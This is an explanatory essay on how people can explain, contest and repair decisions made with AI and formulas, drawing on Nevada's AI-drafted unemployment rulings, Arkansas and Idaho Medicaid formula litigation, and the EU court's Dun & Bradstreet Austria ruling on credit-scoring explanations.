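# Keeping people able to explain, contest and repair decisions made with AI

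## What it takes to explain, contest and repair a decision

Governments, insurers, banks and employers use software to help decide who gets money, treatment, a loan or permission to stay in a country. Some programs apply fixed rules, while others use machine learning to predict an outcome from patterns in past cases. More recently, agencies and firms have begun using language models, a form of generative AI, to summarise files and draft the letters and rulings that officials then sign. A decision is consequential if it materially changes someone's income, care, legal status, liberty or access to a basic service. Lawyers, computer scientists and officials disagree about how much of the work behind such decisions needs a person and what that person must be able to do.

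### One refused claim

Suppose a warehouse worker in Nevada loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. Her employer reports that she quit, but she says the employer stopped giving her shifts. American states generally refuse benefit to people who quit without good cause, so her income for the next few months depends on one field in a record. A clerk may fill in that field, or software may copy it from the employer's form, probably with fewer typing errors. Either way, somebody still needs to be able to open the record, show her the entry and correct it.

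A program can then compare the entry with the rule and refuse the claim in under a second. An official has to be able to tell her which entry and which rule led to the refusal. Software can also fill in the letter, but if the template reads only "you do not meet the eligibility conditions", she may send payslips to prove her earnings when she needed to send the text messages about her shifts.

She appeals and gets a hearing before a referee. Nevada's unemployment agency planned to use generative AI at this stage. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the plan. A Google cloud service would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and would supply the analysis. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it. A referee who disagreed would revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.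 The agency expected a ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours.

If she wins, the agency owes her the back payments. It also has to correct the record, or the next automatic check may refuse her again. It ought to find out whether the employer reported other workers the same way, and a program can search for those files far faster than a clerk. A manager must have the power to order the search, reopen the files and change the form.

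### Explaining, contesting and repairing

Explaining a decision means stating the facts, rule and judgement that produced it in terms the person affected can check. Contesting it means arguing that it was wrong before someone who has the power to change it. Repairing it means correcting the decision, compensating for its effects and changing the practice that produced it. An agency may explain its refusals clearly but offer no appeal, or pay everyone who wins an appeal but keep making the same mistake. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for remedies that apply to the rules as well as the individual outcome.

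*The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) describes contesting as growing out of the practice of mending things, and one of its examples shows how a repair can be left incomplete. Farmers could replace a broken part in a John Deere tractor themselves, but the tractor would not run until a certified technician had validated the work with the company's software. A benefits clerk who can correct a record but cannot make the system recalculate the payment is in much the same position.

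Some faults only show up across many cases. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 specialists in AI regulation about a fraud-prediction model from the French family-benefits agency. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency investigates about 100,000 of them in detail each year. A household can show that it was flagged by mistake, but showing that the model flags a certain kind of household too often takes data on many of them. This is why the interviewees distinguished individual from collective challenges, and courts from channels outside the courts. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law article, goes further and proposes group rights to contest AI systems. The interviewees also warned that neither explaining nor contesting decisions helps much when the policy behind the system is flawed.

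### Contesting is different from recourse

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of help for someone who has been refused: recourse and contesting. Recourse means treating the decision as correct and finding what the person could change to get a better one next time, such as paying off an outstanding loan. Contesting means looking for evidence to overturn a decision the person believes was wrong. Computer scientists have mostly worked on recourse. For the warehouse worker, recourse would mean finding a new job and working long enough to qualify again. That is little use to someone who never quit, and an agency that offers only this advice has assumed, without checking, that its refusal was right.

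Their formal account uses a lender as its example. An applicant with characteristics x has a true probability p(x) of repaying, and the lender has chosen a threshold τ. By its own standards, the lender should approve whenever p(x) is above τ. In practice it has only a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the applicant, x̃, that may contain mistakes, so it approves whenever p̂(x̃) is above τ. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the record is false, the model is inaccurate, or this applicant would have repaid even though most people with her characteristics would not.

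Each fault calls for its own evidence:

- **A false record.** She needs to see the data the lender holds, and to rerun the model with the corrected value.
- **A doubtful model.** The lender can train many models by the same procedure and compare their answers. If 70 out of 100 equally accurate models refuse her and 30 approve, a model picked at random from that process has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her (30 if refusal was right, 70 if it was not). That seems a good reason for someone to look again, though it cannot show by itself that she should get the loan.
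- **An exceptional case.** She needs facts outside the model's fixed list of inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student wrongly accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes.

The standard tools of explainable AI help less than one might expect in contesting a decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the data that would have flipped the result, and a method called LIME estimates which way each characteristic pushed the result. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised a rejected applicant's chance of approval, which contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict establishes at most that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to hers, as most models do, so her own refusal may still be correct.

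### Machines that decide, advise and draft

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Decision support gives a score, summary, recommendation or draft to a person who formally decides. Drafted text is the newest kind of support and, unlike a score, it comes with reasons. A referee who gets a finished ruling only has to sign it, whereas an official who gets a fraud score of 0.8 still has to find grounds for stopping a payment.

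Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that a purely machine decision exists, since people choose the type of model, the training data and the labels. Huq therefore interprets the demand for a human decision as a demand that somebody exercise judgement after the machine has classified the particular person. An engineer's earlier design choices, however sensible, do not meet that demand.

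A tool meant to support decisions can end up making them without anybody having chosen that. Danielle Citron, a law professor, warned in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearing officers tend to presume a computer infallible, which devalues the hearing. One reader, whose summary of the article is reproduced in the blog post *When the law is code*, wrote more bluntly that decision support systems "quickly become decision making systems". The underlying tendency is automation bias, psychologists' term for accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. In 2020 Huq saw no strong evidence of it for machine learning specifically; researchers have since run experiments, some of them on doctors. Deskilling is a slower effect. A person or organisation that hands over a task can lose the ability to do it, and then has trouble noticing when the machine does it badly.

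### What a reviewer needs

Statutes and company policies often promise human review, and European law gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the file, the time, the competence and the authority to reach a different result.

An Australian case that Pasquale discusses shows why the file matters. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over development on land that First Nations women held sacred, a government minister had a statutory duty to consider the representations people had sent in, but relied on a summary of them. The judges held that this was not enough, because the minister was considering, in Justice Kiefel's words, "someone else's view of them". Pasquale applies the reasoning to summaries that a language model writes, and it seems to carry over easily, because a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot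 see what it leaves out.

Referees also need enough time to check the machine's draft against the record. A twenty-minute hearing produces roughly 3,000 words of transcript, which takes more than ten minutes to read, not counting the documents in the case. Nevada's target for this review was five minutes. A referee who presided at the hearing and remembers it might manage that, but one who did not preside will read little besides the machine's draft. Pasquale would not require decision-makers to read everything. In another Australian case, the submissions ran to over 700 pages, and Pasquale would let a minister skip most of them, provided the minister personally considers the arguments that could decide the matter.

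A competent reviewer understands the AI system as well as the law. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan point out in *Shaping Our Tools* that professionals could read the rules in an older expert system because engineers had written them. Many machine-learning models have no such rules to read, so professionals have to infer the reasoning from inputs and outputs, and the model may treat the same person differently later. A reviewer in that position should at least know which facts the system never received.

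Authority is the condition that organisations can most easily grant on paper but withhold in practice. Under the Nevada plan, a referee can agree with the machine by signing, but disagreeing requires a rewrite and an investigation. Over a few hundred cases, that extra work can influence referees even if nobody intends to pressure them. Experts whom Pasquale cites noted that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so an error of fact that the referee signs may never be corrected.

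Outsiders will struggle to tell whether an official reviewed a decision or just signed it. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, has considered random "thoughtfulness audits" of officials. He doubts them, partly because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, and partly because the people with the power to order such audits often don't want them. British and Australian courts may be able to strike down a decision when an official has relied on a tool instead of exercising discretion, but American law has no matching doctrine.

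A reviewer who lacks these conditions still takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and work, named this the "moral crumple zone" in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. Kluttz and colleagues say this happens when new technology takes control away from workers but the liability rules stay the same. A Nevada referee who spends five minutes on each ruling could sign more than ninety in an eight-hour day, and every one would carry the referee's name. Elish proposed dividing responsibility according to the control people actually have, which would put much of it on whoever set the five-minute target.

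### Why demand reasons

An official who must explain in writing why a claim fails has to find a fact and a rule that together justify rejecting it, and sometimes there is no such pair. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write", and the difficulty is a useful sign that the result may be wrong. A language model can produce fluent reasons for either result, so an official who starts from its draft may never run into that difficulty. This seems to be the most important change when a machine drafts the justification, and checking the draft for invented facts does not make up for it.

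Giving a reason also binds the decider in later cases. In the 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is always more general than the result it supports. If the agency refuses the warehouse worker "because she did not turn up for two weeks", it has committed itself, at least presumptively, to treating other absent workers the same way, and a later claimant can hold it to that. Schauer saw a drawback in this, because the decider takes on a commitment about cases nobody has seen yet. The drawback is greater when AI generates the reasons, because the agency then acquires commitments that no official has thought about.

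Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, thought respect for the person mattered in its own right. Huq quotes him on the human "need to explain and justify our actions" and on the injury to self-worth when people lose the chance to do so. Mashaw criticised the US Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the interest at stake and the errors an extra procedure would prevent against the cost of that procedure. In his view, the test treats accuracy as the only purpose of a hearing.

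Citron argues that the same test fails on its own terms because it weighs costs and benefits badly. Working out the logic of a computer system has a high fixed cost, which no single claimant's benefit will ever justify. The gain comes from correcting the same error across a great many files. Citron's account also shows how an organisation can learn from having to give reasons. Programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and neither the public nor the courts can see the changes. For example, a programmer who has to define "quit" might settle on fourteen days without a shift, a rule no legislator chose. If the refusal letter has to state the actual ground, the first claimant to read it will discover the fourteen-day rule.

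For reasons like these, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals have a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They present this right as an addition to regulating whole systems in advance, the approach most American proposals favoured at the time.

### The case for leaving people out

Huq thinks an individual right of this kind is a mistake, at least where it means a right to a human decision, and the argument is strong. Human deciders rely on mental shortcuts, have biases, and often differ from one another on the same case. In one study of asylum rulings that Huq cites, the relevant features of the case explained only about a third of the outcomes. In a study of domestic-violence arraignments, researchers estimated that following a machine's predictions could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20 to 10 per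 cent. People's reasoning is opaque too, even though a judge can offer an account of how they reached a conclusion. As for dignity, a claimant may find it more humiliating to be judged by a bored official than to get an answer from a machine.

Adding a reviewer to a good machine can make the results worse. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places nearly doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Studies of probation officers who overrode a risk score found that the overrides reduced accuracy. Appeals can also favor the wrong people. Huq expects money, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. For the same reason, the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers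 reverse, is a poor guide to the share of all decisions that are wrong. Some undeserving appellants will win, and when the budget is fixed, that leaves less for other people.

Delay also hurts people. A Nevada referee who spends three hours on each ruling gets through two or three appeals a day, while everyone else in the queue goes without income. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, but the city went back to human judgement under pressure from residents and found far fewer. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) is puzzled that lawmakers keep wanting to require a human in the loop despite so much evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, and would have reviewers spend their time auditing the system and improving its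 data.

The studies of overrides may not apply fully to the warehouse worker's appeal. They concern predictions, where an officer trusts a hunch about who will reoffend over the statistics. Her appeal concerns something that has already happened, and she has text messages about it. Huq replies that many legal rules list the relevant facts in advance, so new facts cannot matter. That answers the concern about unexpected facts, but a listed fact can still be recorded wrongly, and the rule in her case depends on whether she quit.

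Huq discusses a real case of this kind. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came out only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that the proper question is whether the system was flawed, and that a single error does not prove it was. That is a fair way to test the system, but an audit that finds a 2 per cent error rate does not identify the people affected or compensate them. Agencies therefore need appeals to find incorrect entries as well as audits to find bad systems, which is roughly what Kaminski and Urban conclude.

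Both sides rely partly on the limits of the technology, and those limits have moved. Huq confined the argument to high-volume predictions and thought machines unsuited to questions with an ethical element, but language models now routinely draft answers to such questions. Pasquale objects that a model merely predicts the next token and lacks the felt experience that lets a judge understand what a refusal does to someone. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, likewise hold that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations, and that pointing to human flaws does not settle the matter. They may be right, but an argument from what models cannot do may not last. Pasquale's other argument is more durable because it concerns the office rather than the machine. In a case like *Tickner*, the legislature gave the decision to a particular person,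 and a better summary would not have discharged that person's duty.

So Huq's argument defeats the blanket demand that a person make every decision, but someone must still be able to correct a false entry. The argument is also a reason not to hire reviewers who lack the time or the case file, since they add delay and noise and catch few errors. Many automated decisions need no human review beforehand. Pasquale's examples are a traffic ticket backed by video of a car passing a red light, and an online application for a sport fishing licence, as long as the applicant can reach a person reasonably soon afterwards. Pasquale considers such cases relatively rare, which is doubtful in terms of numbers, given how many renewals and plainly eligible claims an agency approves. Some governments, including Canada's, grade their safeguards by how much a decision can affect someone.

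Abdication means letting a system settle a consequential matter when no person can give the reasons, hear a challenge or change the result. A human name on the ruling is a poor test of whether this has happened. It would not be abdication for a program to refuse the warehouse worker's claim on its own if a referee then read her messages and could order the agency to pay. It would be much closer to abdication if the referee signed the program's draft after five minutes without reading her messages.

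## Arkansas home care: hours set by a formula the nurses could not explain

In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people should get, and began using a formula instead. The state pays for this care through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 8,000 people were in the programme, ARChoices, which aims to keep them out of nursing homes. An aide comes to the house to help them out of bed, wash them and cook. After the change, nurses from the Arkansas Department of Human Services still visited and asked questions. A department review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of people in the programme had lost hours, according to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people facing cuts.

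This early case involves no machine learning. The formula is a 16-page set of fixed rules, and anyone with the rules and a completed assessment can in principle work out the result by hand. Even so, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

### From answers to hours

Until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and then decided how many hours of care to give. That year the department introduced an electronic questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but according to Legal Aid, nurses still made the decision. From 2016 the answers went into a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which used about 60 of them.

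The formula first puts a person into one of seven ranked clinical categories, which SE Health, a Canadian home-care organisation, lists from "special rehabilitation" down to "reduced physical functions". It then divides the categories into 23 groups according to how much difficulty people have with everyday tasks. Each group gets a fixed number of weekly hours of care. The department chose those numbers itself, and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

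Suppose a nurse is rating how well a woman gets on and off the toilet, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). Last year the nurse entered 4, for extensive assistance, and this year she enters 3, for limited assistance. If the woman's other scores put her near a dividing line, that one point moves her into a lower group, and she gets that group's hours even if the nurse disagrees. Lawyers who studied the formula found that some people lost dozens of hours of help a month when they were scored 3 instead of 4 on any of a handful of items. Losing even 24 hours a month means about 48 minutes less help each day.

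Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, lost 24 hours of care a week although her condition had not changed. A nurse had given her 56 hours, the old maximum. In 2016 an assessor typed in her answers and told her she would get 32, a cut of 43 per cent that came from the new method. Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, who did not seem to understand the result either. Nurses told other clients "It's not me; it's the computer", according to Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the challenge. This was true, but it did not help clients check whether their hours were right.

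### How the errors came to light

De Liban sued in federal court on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, who was 90. At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor behind the formula, to sort Jacobs into a group using her assessment. Fries put her in a different group from the one the department's software had assigned. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the department agreed to restore her hours.

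The department's contractor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported that the omission had hurt about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, which would be roughly 1,500 people. Fries considered the choice between the two versions marginal and would not call the omission an error, because New York used the same version. The contractor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. The contractor's president accepted the blame for that mistake.

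Nobody in the ordinary process could see the whole calculation. Nurses saw only the answers they entered and the hours that came back. Clients received an 18-page report of their answers, so they could object that the nurse had recorded something wrongly or that they could not manage on the new hours. Legal Aid advises clients in its guide to argue both, but neither argument would reveal that the software had skipped a diagnosis. To spot that, a client would have to know that diabetes affected the result and which group it put people in. The contractor believed it was running the right version. The department had no one who could check, and it kept no regular count of people who lost hours. Working through a few dozen files by hand before the launch, including some for people with diabetes, would probably have revealed the fault.

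Appeals did not expose the fault either. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued procedural points. An official who looked only at that overturn rate, less than 5 per cent, might have thought the formula was working well. Winning an appeal also left the formula unchanged, a general weakness of individual appeals that Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out. Exposing the fault took a federal lawsuit, and Jacobs had died by the time the court awarded Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs, covering 378.9 hours of lawyers' work.

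After officials learned of the faults, they still had to decide who would get their hours back. In internal emails about the cerebral palsy error, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". More than a year after the trial, an official believed the software was still leaving out diabetes.

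### Two different failures of notice

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on the narrow issue of notice, finding that the department's letters had not properly told people why they were losing hours. The state won on her claim that it lacked ascertainable standards, and the judge dismissed her complaints about the hearings without deciding them. An accompanying order required the letters to explain a reduction in "plain and clear terms", with specific references to the method and to the person's health. The order provided part of what Citron calls technological due process, but it left the formula in place.

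The department rewrote its letters, added lists of the answers that had changed since the previous year, and resumed the cuts. Dobbs, who had got her hours back after the ruling, lost them again, but the department quietly restored them while she was appealing. A list of changed answers explains very little for someone in her position, because the change was in the method.

After the judge in the federal case dismissed Bradley Ledgerwood's claim for lack of standing, he and six other people sued in state court in January 2017. They challenged how the department had adopted the formula. Arkansas law requires agencies to give the public notice of proposed rules, and the plaintiffs argued that the department's notice had never disclosed the switch to RUGs. They alleged that they had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human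 Services v. Ledgerwood*. The harms they described included going without food and lying in soiled clothing. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them and ruled that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the notice did not describe the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. The state case was about what the department had to tell the public beforehand, rather than what it had to tell each person, which was the issue in the federal case. Neither court decided whether 32 hours were enough for someone like Dobbs. The department could in principle have kept every group and every allotment by writing better letters and holding a proper consultation.

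The state ruling also held up applications and assessments for people outside the lawsuit. By June 2018, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 participants were overdue for assessment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The department said it had no lawful way to process them. Federal Medicaid officials had told it that they would not approve a return to nurses' discretion, though De Liban replied that the officials were responding to a "very short and slanted" letter from the state. When the department tried to bring the formula back by emergency rule, Griffen held it in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned that finding.

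### Idaho opened up the formula and its data

Lawyers in Idaho were able to examine their state's formula more closely. Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability. Many budgets fell in 2011, some by as much as 42 per cent. The state refused to disclose its calculation because it considered the formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the class action that followed.

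The secret formula was mostly addition and subtraction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows the calculation for one plaintiff, K.C. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. With the formula alone, K.C. could have checked the arithmetic, but not whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to subtract.

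Idaho built its budget tool on poor data. It began with 3,512 participant records and could use only 733. One of the faulty records showed a budget of $24 million. The state's own staff estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of participants would get too little, but nobody had checked how many actually did. Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. The Arkansas plaintiffs never got a comparable ruling on the substance of their formula.

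Idaho also let a person reconsider the software's figure until the state abolished that step, and 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets went up. That is a much higher rate than nine wins in 196, though it is not the tool's error rate. The difference is probably due in good part to what the reviewer was allowed to change. Idaho's hearing officers, by contrast, could not modify a budget. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's legal director in the state, recalled that people deciding appeals considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the tool.

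In June 2016 the court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* gave participants the right to copy the formula, the software, the data behind it and the assessors' training manuals. Members of the public got nearly the same right. The judgment excluded a copyrighted test booklet for scoring people's abilities, but Winmill had already ordered the state to plan a way for people to use the relevant pages in their appeals, because a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. In November 2025 the ACLU still reported on its page that Idaho had not introduced a fair system, despite this access and the court's appointment of a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

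### Was the formula more consistent than the nurses?

Arkansas argued that nurses' discretion invited favouritism and that a formula would be more objective. A formula does give identical hours to people with identical answers, which no large group of nurses could promise. But recipients pointed out that the state had no evidence of favouritism, and nurses still had to choose the answers. One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee. De Liban also found people whose scores varied wildly between assessments although their condition had not changed, but Fries replied that studies suggest this is rare.

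Consistent hours may still be the wrong hours. When researchers adapted the formula to home care, using 804 clients in Michigan, its groups explained 33.7 per cent of the variance in the daily cost of care. In 2023, Bolster-Foucault and colleagues reported that the groups explained 23.34 per cent of the variance in care time for clients in transitional home care. Most of the variation is therefore between people in the same group. This matters less to a planner with thousands of clients, because many of the differences average out. The Canadian Institute for Health Information's *RUG-III-HC Grouping Methodology* (2017) describes the same system as a decision-support tool for planning and allocating resources. But the formula is a weak basis for telling one woman that she gets 32 hours and no more. Nurses might not predict need any better, but Arkansas offered no comparison.

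Consistency doesn't justify the size of the cuts either. The formula estimates how much more care one group needs than another, and the state decides how many hours to give. Fries had advised states to phase in the new hours and to let people adjust the results. He said Arkansas had ignored the advice.

Fries accepted that most people could not follow the formula but saw no problem with that, saying, "My washing machine isn't simple." But Jacobs could not tell that her hours were wrong the way the owner of a washing machine can see that the clothes are still dirty. The Louisiana Department of Health, which used a related formula, had a template letter that gave a person's old group, the new group and the reason for the change, such as the end of physical therapy. Arkansas could have explained its formula too, but it had adopted the formula without making sure that anyone on its staff understood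 it.

### What replaced it

Arkansas switched to a different system in January 2019. Nurses from a contractor, Optum, now ask the questions, and another algorithm sorts people into tiers to decide whether they qualify. To set hours, the state planned to estimate the minutes of help each person needs and cap yearly spending by level of need. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* put the proposed caps at $20,000 for people who need help with two out of three basic activities and $5,000 for those with less extensive needs. Minutes are easier to explain than assignment to a group, since a client can compare the time allowed for a bath with how long a bath takes. A spending cap is also easy to state, but it has little to do with how long a person's care takes.

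The new system also found 30 per cent of those in the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side. Jacquelyn Dearmore, who kept her place but lost hours, complained that the letter she received did not give adequate reasons. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit allowed her claim to proceed and saw "no fundamental difference" between her case and that of Jacobs. The department had also stopped care for Dearmore and two other people while their appeals were pending, which it conceded was a mistake. They went without help for two to three months.

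The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each of the three, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The state also agreed to fix its appeals process, give better reasons for cuts and track key statistics.

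## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: what a right to an explanation requires

Arkansas agreed to give better reasons only after years of lawsuits. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, has given people a general right to information about automated decisions since it took effect in 2018. They can use this right against companies as well as governments. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a company had to explain an individual decision or only describe its system in general terms. A dispute over a cheap phone contract largely settled the question.

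An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had good reason to ask what the agency had done with her data.

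CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the case went to an Austrian court. The court found, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or even a sufficient reason for withholding it. CK then had to seek enforcement of that decision from Vienna's city council. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* recounts that the agency gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. In February 2022 a Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the agency had to provide. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

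### Why the agency owed her an explanation

The phone company refused the contract based on the agency's calculation. Two articles of the GDPR determine which of them has to explain that calculation.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask whether the company made such a decision and obtain the "meaningful information" that CK wanted.

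In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected an argument credit agencies had used to answer these requests, that they only supplied a score and the lender decided. In the German case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

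The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

After *SCHUFA*, a company cannot rely on a signature to show that a human decided. If a bank employee reads the score and signs the refusal, but almost always follows the score, the decision took place when the agency calculated the score. At a lender that regularly approves people with low scores after reading their bank statements, the staff do judge the case. An applicant will find it hard to tell these lenders apart, since only the lender knows how often its staff depart from the score. Courts and regulators would have to ask for those figures.

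### What the Court required

The judges began with the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". They found that "meaningful" has different senses in the GDPR's language versions, and treated those senses as complementary. They then relied on the GDPR's other rules on information to require plain and intelligible language. Finally, they concluded that the purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. An explanation is therefore adequate only if CK can use it to decide whether to challenge the result.

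The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

To explain what it actually applied, an organisation has to keep a record of the software version it ran and the data that went in. The contractor in Arkansas believed it was running the right version of the care formula, but its software ignored diabetes, so even a clear explanation of that version would have been wrong.

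Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet the requirement, because an ordinary person could not follow either one. The formula can still be useful, as it was in Idaho, where lawyers needed it to show that the state's budget tool was unreliable. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers in CK's position still have no direct right to the weights.

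A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. It cannot withhold everything. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

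This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. But a regulator looking at the file alone may not recognise a false entry, whereas CK would know at once if an address or a debt was not hers. Her own data should therefore be withheld from her only as a last resort, even if the weights stay secret.

### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose Marta applies for the same kind of contract. The credit agency in this invented example uses a simple points system, and an applicant needs 600 points to pass.

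| Item | Marta's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | Same for everyone | 550 |
| Time at current address | 3 years, at 20 points a year | +60 |
| Monthly income | €1,900 (40 points for €2,000 or more) | 0 |
| Unpaid bills in the past three years | 1, at minus 50 points each | −50 |
| Total | | 560 |

The unpaid bill, from fourteen months ago, is for €45 of electricity at Marta's previous flat. The next tenant used the electricity, and Marta had moved out almost two years before the bill. Without it she would have 610 points, enough to get the phone.

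The agency might send Marta a list of factors: "We considered your address history, income and payment record." This would be equally true of every other applicant. Marta would probably guess that her income was the problem. The letter would also fail the Court's test, because she could not see how the agency had used her data.

The agency might instead send a counterfactual explanation: "With a monthly income of €2,000 you would have passed." This is true, since the extra income would add 40 points and bring her to exactly 600, and it is useful advice on how to pass. But if Marta follows it, she will ask for extra shifts while somebody else's unpaid electricity bill stays on her record. The agency could have written, just as truthfully, that she would have passed with two more years at her address, or without the unpaid bill. Only the explanation that mentioned the bill would have prompted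 her to question it.

The agency could also send Marta the table, with the date and address on the bill. She could check each line in a few minutes and send back her old tenancy agreement. The agency could then delete the wrong entry and recalculate the score. This explanation needs no advanced technique, and it works whichever entry is wrong.

The Court suggested that a company might tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. That is useful alongside the data, but Marta's case shows why a company should not be able to send only one counterfactual it has chosen.

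### When a counterfactual helps

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reach a similar conclusion about errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have mistyped a figure, used the wrong formula or relied on old data. Aisha would notice the error if the bank told her the ratio she needed, because she could calculate that hers was already lower. But nothing ensures that the bank will pick that counterfactual from the many true ones. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her to confirm her record, then rerun the application with any corrections.

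They call the existence of many true counterfactuals the Rashomon problem. It causes more trouble when an applicant is challenging a decision than when the applicant is seeking ordinary advice, because in a challenge the company and the applicant want different things. A company that would rather not admit a mistake can choose the explanation least likely to expose one. Other philosophers call this "explanation hacking".

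Counterfactuals are most useful when the complaint is discrimination. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" gives a rejected applicant grounds to demand a review, while a list of the data on file might never reveal that race made the difference. An explanation chosen for recourse will tend to leave this out because the applicant can't act on it. Companies would also have to test combinations of characteristics. A model might still reject an applicant if you changed only race or only sex, yet accept the same person as a white man. With one alternative for each characteristic, two characteristics require three tests, three require seven and ten require 1,023.

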